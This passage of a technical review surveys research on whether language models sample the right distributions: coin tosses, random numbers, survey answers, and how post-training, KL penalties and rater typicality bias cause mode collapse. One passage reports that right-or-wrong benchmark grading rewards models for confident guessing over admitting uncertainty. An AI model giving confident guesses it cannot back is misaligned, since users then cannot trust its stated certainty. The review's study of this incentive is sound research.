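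These were small models from around 2019 to 2021, and the ratings only approximate the event distribution. For example, the ratings put lemons at 73% yellow, which reflects how people use a five-point scale as well as how lemons look. The comparison is still good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the books and the ratings differed and the models were closer to the books.

Better data can reduce the bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) cites an older example in which models wrongly learned that people murder more often than they breathe, because "people murder" is the more common phrase. According to the paper, large collections of commonsense statements overcame this problem in text models by supplying the facts that people leave out. The missing half of every coin record or film discussion may be harder to collect, because those texts do not exist.

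### Whether real models act as witnesses or guessers

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave openly available models 50 versions of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads the higher probability. The team then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads. Base models mostly still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated percentage. With our 70% coin, such a model would look accurate by luck. With a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, its total variation distance from the true distribution would be about 0.50.

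Reporting bias could produce a lean toward heads, but the failure to use the stated figure is harder to explain that way. The prompt describes a toss that the writer saw, so on Wagner and Abend's account a faithful reporter should reproduce the stated figure. One could argue that a writer who mentions a coin's bias is probably telling a story and picks the outcome to suit the plot, but the experiment doesn't test that.

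Showing the models example tosses worked better than describing the coin. Three tosses in the prompt brought the models' probabilities much closer to the coin's bias, although even 100 did not make them match it. The models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but gave more weight to recent tosses. In one family of models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones were no better. All the models are small by 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

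*BayesBench* (2026) words the prompt differently, listing the tosses so far and asking the model to predict the next one. It compares the model's probability of heads with (1 + heads so far) / (2 + tosses so far), the correct estimate if every bias was equally likely at the start. After 15 heads in 20 tosses, this estimate is 16/22, or 73%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models frequently moved toward 0% or 100% even when the correct estimate was far from both.

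*BayesBench* describes the larger models as overconfident, but their behavior also fits a strategy of identifying the more likely side and naming it every time. To distinguish these explanations, one could have the same model continue the list of tosses without asking for a prediction. If it wrote heads about 73% of the time there and nearly 100% of the time when asked to predict, it would have learned the bias correctly but treated the request for a prediction as a question about which side is more likely. If it also wrote nearly all heads in the list, "overconfident" would be the better description.

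### What a model ought to match

People disagree about what models should do as well as what they do. Wagner and Abend make their case with the question "Is Earth flat or round?" Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. Its answers would match the population's, but in about one conversation in ten it would reply, possibly with complete confidence, that the Earth is flat. They contrast it with a model that always replies that the evidence shows a round Earth and that a minority believes otherwise.

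A model that mirrors people can be less accurate than their majority answer, even when nobody holds a strange belief. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent. The majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time, but a model that draws its answer from the same population will be right only 60% of the time. The majority loses this advantage when people share the same mistake, so the advantage depends on the subject.

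Wagner and Abend aim this criticism partly at Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, who describe three ways for a model to reflect human disagreement:

- An Overton pluralistic model covers all the reasonable answers, for example by setting them out in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable.
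- A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when the user asks for it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Distributional pluralism is mainly a proposal for simulating populations, for example to test a survey before paying people to take it. Sorensen and colleagues say that random variation is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control, and that nobody has settled which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should represent. They also concede that such a model would often voice harmful opinions if those opinions are common, and suggest limiting it to a window of reasonable answers as a possible remedy.

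In the Earth example, deleting "flat" and rescaling the rest gives 89% round and 11% unsure. This removes the false answer but leaves the model's distribution at a total variation distance of 0.10 from the population's. The window also needs a definition. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it, and a tenth of adults might qualify. If so, excluding "flat" would require the further restrictions that they allow to be imposed from above.

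Even when the population is named, its true distribution of answers has to be estimated. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the goal as matching a declared group's answers to a given question, and notes that researchers know those answers only through observations. A survey of about 100 people can easily miss the true shares by several percentage points, so matching the survey more closely may not bring a model closer to the population.

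Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give matching a larger role in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They want calibration to be a primary target of evaluation and training, alongside accuracy. They begin every diagnosis by asking which distribution a model produces and which it should produce. They use "calibration" for four different comparisons.

| Kind of miscalibration | What to compare | With what | Example of a failure |
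|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution specified in the prompt | Choosing 7 in over 60% of requests for a random number from 1 to 10 |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | Whether the claim is correct | Stating confidently that "strawberry" contains two Rs |
| Distributional | The spread of valid answers | A reference distribution | Filling stories about Black characters with the same few slang words |
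| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability | Its actual success | Spending a thousand tokens on 2 + 3 |

Only the probabilistic and distributional kinds require a model to give answers in particular proportions. A model that always gives its single best answer, with an accurate statement of confidence, could pass the semantic test and completely fail the distributional test. Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that these are separate problems by saying that all four come from a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. That seems plausible for wrong facts and wasted effort, but less convincing for stories, where the model may write the same kind of story each time without being uncertain about anything.

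They accept that in some applications users want one best answer. Even then, they argue, developers need a reliable measure of uncertainty inside the system to decide when to show several options, consult a tool or call in a person. Wagner and Abend would agree that developers need such a measure, but would look for it in what the model writes. Hu and colleagues also accept estimates from repeated sampling.

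The two sides do conflict over coins. Hu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model can state that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but does not draw heads at that rate. Wagner and Abend see nothing wrong with this if the model is asked to guess. Both can be right, because of the requests "Guess the next toss" and "Toss this coin for me", only the second is for a random draw.

Wagner and Abend are right about questions with a checkable answer, such as the shape of the Earth. What the public believes doesn't affect which answer is true, and a small chance of a false answer doesn't help the user. But their view doesn't hold when the prompt asks the model to answer as a randomly chosen American adult would. The model should then say "flat" about as often as American adults do, and filtering out that answer would make the simulated survey inaccurate.

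Hu and colleagues are also right about requests for a random number, a coin toss or a sample from a stated distribution. No single reply can be wrong, since 7 is as good a random number as 3. Scoring replies one at a time therefore cannot detect that a model nearly always outputs 7, because the error is visible only in the proportions over many replies.

Requests for a story, a name or something to read have many good answers, and a model that gives everyone the same one leaves most of them unused. This supports Hu and colleagues' demand for variety, but matching how often people give each answer is only one possible target. A library might prefer a model that recommends little-known books more often than people do.

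On contested moral and political questions, a random draw would give each user one side's view and hide the disagreement. Overton pluralism suits these questions better when there is room for a full reply, as long as the reply does not present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. When the model must choose between fixed options, matching a named population's answers makes sense if the purpose is to learn what that population thinks.

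## Where the spread of answers is lost: post-training and decoding

A base model may already give answers in the wrong proportions. Post-training and decoding can each change the proportions again. To separate these causes, researchers compare a base model with the assistant built from it, using tasks whose correct distribution is undisputed.

### Base models and their assistants

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked three small base models and their assistant versions to draw at random from five target distributions: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. For each target, they collected 200 answers and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target.

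| Model | Average distance, base model | Average distance, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models' error was roughly 37% to 56% as large as the assistants'. Some of this error is noise, since even a perfect sampler would typically miss an even five-way target by about 0.06 in 200 draws. Post-training didn't increase the error on every target. On the 70/30 choice, Llama's assistant came closer than its base model (0.02 against 0.15).

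More training does not by itself cause the loss. Qwen2.5-Coder, which Qwen's developers made by training the same base model on trillions of additional tokens without instructions, had an average distance of 0.17. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after every stage, the distance rose each time:

- 0.24 for the base model
- 0.32 after training on example replies
- 0.41 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies
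- 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Jang and colleagues also varied how much of the change that post-training makes to a model's weights they added. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5's distance was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that post-training causes much of the loss, at least in models of this size.

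### Errors that are there from the start

Base models also state falsehoods, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that we should expect this even if the training text contains no errors. They relate writing a valid statement to the easier task of recognizing one. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and let the model classify a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then, for any base model,

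error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own output lands above the threshold and how often the training text does. Training with log loss keeps δ small because, if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss, as in the argument by Nakkiran and colleagues.

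No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. The theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem divides replies into valid ones and errors, and does not constrain the proportions of the different valid replies. A model that answered the reading question with "magazines" every time would make no errors. The theorem therefore explains why a base model may scatter its probability over wrong dates, but not why it gives acceptable answers in the wrong proportions. It also implies that where facts are this hard to learn, a model that avoids false statements cannot be calibrated in this sense, so post-training that removes the falsehoods has to move the model away from the text distribution.

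### Why rewarding accuracy favors a single answer

Suppose a model earns one point whenever its answer to the reading question matches a random respondent's. Moving one percentage point of probability from newspapers to magazines raises its average score by 0.01 × (0.500 − 0.439), or about 0.0006. Each further percentage point adds the same amount, so the score keeps rising until the probability of "newspapers" reaches zero.

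*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the same happens with any reward that has a single best reply, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly and training has tried every possible reply. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure toward a single reply to the goal of maximizing average reward.

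Tests of language models often reward guessing in the same way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage confident guesses. OpenAI's charts, reprinted in the paper, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but not afterward.

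As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with probability *c* of being right then scores *c* − 9(1 − *c*) on average, which is positive only if *c* is above 90%.

This would discourage invented birthdays but would not make a model reproduce a spread of answers. On the reading question, "magazines" would still have a better expected score than "newspapers". Since neither reaches 90%, the best reply would be "I don't know".

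OpenAI's GPT-4o behaves much as we would expect from a model rewarded for accuracy. When Jang and colleagues asked it to output A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. It evidently used the stated probabilities only to identify the more likely answer. The experiment doesn't show which part of GPT-4o's training produced this behavior.

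### What a KL penalty preserves

The penalty that developers use to limit such changes is β times the KL divergence of the new model's distribution from the old one's, where β sets its strength. If *r*(*y*) is the reward for a reply *y*, the best possible new distribution is

new(*y*) = old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write *p*\* for the distribution on the right. Rearranging the objective, which is average reward minus the penalty, turns it into β ln *Z* − β × KL(new, *p*\*). The first term does not depend on the new model, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means that the new distribution is *p*\*.

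*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence.

Suppose the old model matches the survey exactly, and "magazines" earns one point more than each of the other answers.

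| Strength of the penalty, β | Magazines | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents mode collapse. Korbak and colleagues credit it with keeping the old model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in common settings, the best distribution under the penalty is concentrated on few answers. This can happen when the penalty is weak. With β at 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It can also happen when two answers have equal rewards, because the penalty then leaves their ratio unchanged. If the old model gives one correct solution 99 times as often as another,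 so does the best new model.

Both sides accept the formula, and each is partly right about the case of equal rewards. In that case, the penalty preserves the old model's proportions, so if raters scored all four reading answers equally, ideal training would leave the survey shares intact. This is what we want if the old model matched the target, but it cannot make answers that the old model rarely gave more common.

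### When raters prefer familiar wording

Raters may not score equally good answers equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper mainly about a prompting method, propose that people favor text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias, and use the old model's log probability as a measure of how typical a reply is:

*r*(*y*) = true quality of *y* + α ln old(*y*)

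A positive α means that raters prefer the more typical of two equally good replies. Putting this reward into the formula for the best new distribution adds a factor of exp((α/β) ln old(*y*)), which is the same as old(*y*) to the power α/β. The result is

new(*y*) ∝ old(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. If two such answers had old probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α/β is 2, the exponent is 3 and the weights are 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 77% and 23%.

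On the reading question, the same exponent gives 59.7% magazines, 40.3% newspapers, 0.03% road signs and less than 0.01% billboards. The two leading answers both remain common, while the rare ones almost disappear. Typicality bias of this strength therefore can't explain why a model always gives the same answer if the old model gave another answer almost as often. To turn a 60/40 split into 99/1, α/β would have to be above 10.

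The bias acts on exact wordings, so a less popular answer can become the more likely one if everyone words it the same way. Suppose the 60% answer is spread evenly over ten phrasings, while the 40% answer has only one. Each of the ten phrasings then has a probability of 6%, and cubing and renormalizing the probabilities leaves the 60% answer with about 3% in total.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four more collections, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance, although one of those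 collections used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

A preference for typical text thus seems real, but its size in the formula is uncertain because the team measured α using the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. Some of the apparent bias may also be a preference for clearer writing, since two equally correct replies can differ in clarity.

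### When the examples are too much alike

Mistral's assistant also lost accuracy, although its developers say they trained it only on example replies, without a reward. Such training uses log loss, so accuracy may have dropped because the examples vary too little.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this in Olmo 3, a model family whose training data and model copies from every stage are public. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the model produced by Think's first stage and then learned from a broader mixture. RL-Zero was trained without these examples or preference pairs.

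| Version | Change from example replies | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Training on the broader mixture recovered a median of 40% of what Think had lost at the same stage, which suggests that the data matter as well as the method. If two models supply all the examples, a new model that learns them well will be about as repetitive as those two.

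Think's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet diversity rose slightly. The formulas can still be right, because they describe the best possible result of unlimited training, and a real run stops long before that. But a developer can't predict the loss of diversity from the type of reward.

Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of bad answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs on a set of programming tasks, just 38% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the drop came from removing wrong programs. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained. For stories, an AI judge preferred the post-trained models to the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

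*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that after post-training, a model's answers can be either less or more varied than the target distribution, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Asking models for random numbers

The most thorough test of whether language models can draw random values from a given distribution is in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), by Gu, De and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. For each test, they made 1,024 independent calls to a model, asking for one random value each time. The target distributions were uniform over the digits 0 to 9, uniform over the interval from 0 to 1, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

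They then ran goodness-of-fit tests, which give the chance that draws from the target distribution itself would differ from it at least as much as the model's draws did. Two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Gemini failed on all three targets. The best result was Gemini 3.0 Pro's on the bell curve, with a chance of about 2 in 10⁴². Larger and newer models failed as well.

With so many draws, a model with even a slight bias fails such a test, so the models' probabilities are more informative. The team switched off reasoning and read the probability of each digit directly, which lets us calculate the total variation distance from a uniform distribution.

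| Model | Most probable digit | Distance from an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 13.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 66.2% | 0.77 |
| OLMo3-7B, base | 13.6% | 0.11 |
| OLMo3-7B, post-trained | 69.4% | 0.65 |

The base models are much closer to even but are still not reliable random number generators. In a typical run of 1,024 draws from their probabilities, the chi-squared statistic the team used for digits would be about 94 for Qwen and 83 for OLMo. An even source would exceed 17 only about 5% of the time.

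The order of the options also affects which one the model picks. When the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favored "up". When it listed "up, down, left, right, fire", the model favored "left" and "right". The third item was among the favorites both times. Similarly, Gemini models tended to make C the correct answer when they wrote multiple-choice questions with four options.

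### Why decoding and reasoning do not repair the draws

In theory, raising the temperature could undo some of this damage. If typicality bias had raised every probability to the power 3, and each answer were one token, sampling at temperature 3 would restore the original proportions exactly. In practice, the gaps between probabilities are often much larger. For some targets, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for its two most probable tokens differed by more than 14. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

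Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and many settings for top-*p* and for top-*k*, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. None of the settings produced a distribution that passed. The draws still failed when they raised the temperature as far as 10, and the models often broke the required answer format because a high temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely.

Written reasoning did not solve the problem either. The models described the targets correctly but still picked one of their usual numbers. In one example, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning describes an imaginary random number generator producing a 3, but the model answered 8. Qwen3-8B did worse with reasoning switched off, choosing 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

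Reasoning may work better if the model first writes a random string and then calculates its answer from that string, as in Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*. The company reports that with this method, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 come close to the accuracy of true random sampling. This is probably because a long string combines many small random choices, so no single favored choice decides the answer.

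Models did well when the randomness came from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a color from a list of seven. Given 0.639, a Qwen3 model multiplied it by 7, rounded 4.48 down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose purple. When given such numbers, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for the bell curve.

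Other sources of randomness were less dependable:

- When the prompt included all the earlier draws, a model came reasonably close to an even distribution of digits. However, it tended to avoid numbers near the previous one, so the draws were not independent.
- When the team asked for 1,024 values in a single reply, the values sometimes repeated in a cycle of ten.
- When Gemini models could run code, they called a standard random number generator, but the software started it from the same seed each time. Gemini 3.0 Pro drew correctly once the prompt told it to use the current time as the seed.
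- When the models had to choose their own seed, they favored certain seeds.

These failures can weaken security. In one test, the prompt told a model to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability because an attacker would learn its habits. The attacker then struck the server that the model inspected least, and succeeded whenever the model inspected a different one. If the model chose evenly, the attacker would succeed 75% of the time. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

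### One coin in four languages

The wording of a request can change the sampled answers even when the target distribution stays the same. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. They repeated each request 50 times at temperature 1, and the models answered without reasoning. The table shows how often three of the models gave their more common answer.

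| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |

With a fair coin, the more common side would exceed 64% in only about 3% of such tests. In each language, at least one model gave skewed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one side at least 90% of the time in every language, but it favored heads in French and tails in the other three.

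A fair coin has the same odds in every language, so these models did not reproduce the event distribution. They may partly reflect the text distribution, since French and Chinese writers might report heads at different rates. The study didn't measure those rates or test base models, so it can't show whether the differences come from the pretraining text or from post-training. When a model is used to simulate a survey, translating the questions could change the results even if the simulated population stays the same.

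### What follows for the competing views

Base models come closer to the targets than assistants do, as supporters of the simulator view would expect. But an even spread over ten digits is weak evidence that a model matches the world, because a model with no information about the next digit would also spread its probability evenly.

Uneven targets are a better test of whether a model follows the prompt. One target in the study by Jang and colleagues gave the five options 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Ignoring the prompt and choosing evenly would give a total variation distance of 0.30 from this target. The three base models had distances of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36, so none did better. Similarly, the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested mostly ignored a coin's stated bias. Base models may still reproduce proportions they have seen in text, but these experiments give little reason to trust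 them with proportions that a prompt only describes.

The results also fit Wagner and Abend's account, in which post-training moves a model from the text distribution toward the response distribution. A model that gives only the mode guesses well. But guessing well doesn't help in the server test, where the prompt asks for an even random choice and that choice is also the best policy. The evidence from that test therefore favors Hu and colleagues.

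These experiments give the most support to having the model write out its probabilities. The assistants could interpret a target distribution and turn a supplied random number into a correct draw, so ordinary software could do the drawing. Olmo 3 offers some support for training models to draw correctly, since a broader set of examples restored part of the lost variety, but more variety doesn't ensure that the answers appear in the right proportions.

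## How closely models reproduce people's answers to surveys

If a model imitates whichever writers fit its prompt, a prompt that describes a group should produce that group's answers. *Out of One, Many* supported this idea for presidential votes, but for most survey questions, no trait predicts the answer as well as party loyalty predicts a vote.

To test the idea on other questions, researchers take the target distribution from a survey. For "How much do you trust vaccines?", the target is the share of respondents who chose "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" or "not at all". Researchers then obtain the model's distribution in one of three ways:

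- They label the options A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of each letter as the next token, rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1.
- They ask the question many times and count the replies.
- They ask the model to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option, which gives a stated distribution.

If every reply is a single letter, counting replies at temperature 1 should give the same result as reading token probabilities, apart from sampling noise. But assistants often write more than a letter, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that their first-token probabilities often don't match the answer they eventually give.

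### Early tests and their problems

OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023, made token probabilities the usual way to measure a model's distribution of answers. It contains 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and Santurkar and colleagues used it to compare nine models with American demographic groups, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026).

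Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each, at temperature 1. In six, nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question about politics, morality or economic preference, although people had given varied answers. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the replies were as uniform as if the question had one right answer.

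Most of these uniform answers stayed the same when the team changed the order of the options, but one reversed. GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the options came in the opposite order.

The order of the answer choices also affects token probabilities. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. All the models had a marked bias for or against the letter A, whichever answer it stood for. To remove such biases, the team shuffled the answers among the letters and averaged the results. The averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, whereas Americans split almost evenly by sex but mostly answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

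Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a model whose answers are spread almost evenly across the options resembles whichever group has the most even answers. This undermines a common reading of survey scores, suggested by earlier researchers, that models resemble the groups best represented in their training data. The prompts did not describe a particular person, so the study tested default answers, not what a detailed prompt can recover. Among models with more than 70 billion parameters, instruction tuning brought the answers somewhat closer to the census.

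### One model, several results

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the three methods on the same questions. It used American and international opinion questions and a new survey in which 346 people rated their interest in books. Each prompt named a group, and some also included that group's real answers to five other questions. Instead of drawing separate samples, the researchers had the model write 30 answer letters in one reply, so each letter could depend on the earlier ones. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and people's.

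| Source of the distribution | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| 30 letters in one reply | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities, with temperature adjusted | 0.273 | 0.469 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |
| Even split, without a model | 0.363 | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were much less accurate than an even split across the answers, which requires no knowledge of the group. The distributions it stated had 37% less error than the even split. Some of the error in the 30-letter replies is noise, since 30 draws from the true distribution would still miss by 0.115 on average.

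Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, studied why stated distributions do better than token probabilities. They asked three open models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, as people from a given country. The most probable answer was about equally accurate with either method, but token probabilities were far too concentrated, while stated distributions were slightly flatter than people's answers.

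The two methods also disagreed about the most probable answer on 37% of the questions. A model can therefore report that most people in a country would choose one option, but choose a different one when asked to answer as someone from that country. An accurate reported distribution shows that the model has information about a group, but not that its answers as simulated members of the group will match that distribution.

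*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but slightly increased the distance from people's answers, from 0.288 to 0.338.

### What an average score can hide

Many of these studies report an alignment score instead of total variation distance. For each question, it is

1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1)

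with the distance measured in steps along the answer scale. Researchers average the score over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

High scores are easy to get. Suppose people choose the four options on a scale 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that chose each option equally often would score 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83, because its answers would have to move only half a step on average, out of a possible three, to match people's.

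Averaging over questions can also hide a model's complete failure on the questions that divide people. In an invented survey of ten yes-or-no questions, 96% of people answer "yes" to each of eight questions, and people split 50–50 on each of the other two.

| Model | Eight agreed questions | Two divided questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Misses by 13 points on every question | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

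The averages are equal, but the model that always answers "yes" is useless for finding out where opinion is divided, because its answers never show any disagreement.

### Countries and religions

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models' stated distributions with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt did not name a country, GPT-5 had the highest average score (0.8621). In the paper's detailed ranking for DeepSeek-R1, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and furthest from those of people in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

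Mongolia also scored surprisingly high, and the 2025 paper suggested that DeepSeek-R1 might have learned about it indirectly from regional media. *Speak vs. Know*, by the same researchers, explains a similar result for OLMo-3.1-32B more simply. Mongolia ranked second of the 66 because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly. The problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in token probabilities can thus affect stated distributions too.

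Prompts moved the answers toward a named population. Telling GPT-5 to answer as someone from China raised its score for China from 0.835 to 0.895, and the equivalent prompt for Germany raised its score there from 0.883 to 0.913. Adding five real answer distributions and translating everything into Chinese brought the score for China to 0.904. Across models, countries and kinds of prompt, translation helped in more than 82% of comparisons, though on its own it slightly lowered GPT-5's score for Germany. These gains support the simulator view, but the best result came partly from real survey data in the prompt.

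In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) used token probabilities and Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories to test how closely models reproduce people's answers. GPT-4o Mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and 90.2% on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. They conclude that models represent public opinion well in general but misrepresent religious views.

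The breakdown by topic makes religion look less exceptional. GPT-4o Mini scored lower on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religious ones, and Gemini scored slightly lower on miscellaneous questions (89.5%). How much translation helped depended on the measure. For Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, prompting in Sinhala cut the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.47 to 0.32, but the Hellinger distance only from 0.49 to 0.47. Both measures run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

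### Where people agree and where they divide

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, made the even split part of the score:

100 × (1 − model's total variation distance / even split's total variation distance)

A model that does only as well as an even split scores 0. The score divides by the even split's average distance over each dataset, because its distance on a perfectly divided question is zero and can't be used as a divisor. On the ten invented questions, the model that always answers "yes" scores 64 overall, but 89 on the agreed questions and −36 on the divided ones.

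The benchmark combines 20 datasets of opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgments by people in more than 130 countries. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning before the answer made little difference. When the prompt named a specific group, scores fell by an average of 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for those defined by gender. This supports Shankar and colleagues' concern about religion, although the questions were chosen because groups differ on them.

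Hu, Baumann and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Where people agreed most, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people became more divided, and disappeared when the entropy of their answers reached about 80% of its maximum, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76% to 24%. On questions that divided people more than this, the base models did better.

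The team's explanation for this is that tuned models follow the instructions better, but their answers have too little spread. However, the team also measured the two kinds of model differently, using token probabilities for base models and stated distributions for tuned ones. If base models' letter probabilities are close to even, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, these models will automatically do well on questions that divide people and badly on questions where people agree. Their advantage on divided questions is therefore weak evidence that they know how people divide. The best base model scored only 15.90 overall.

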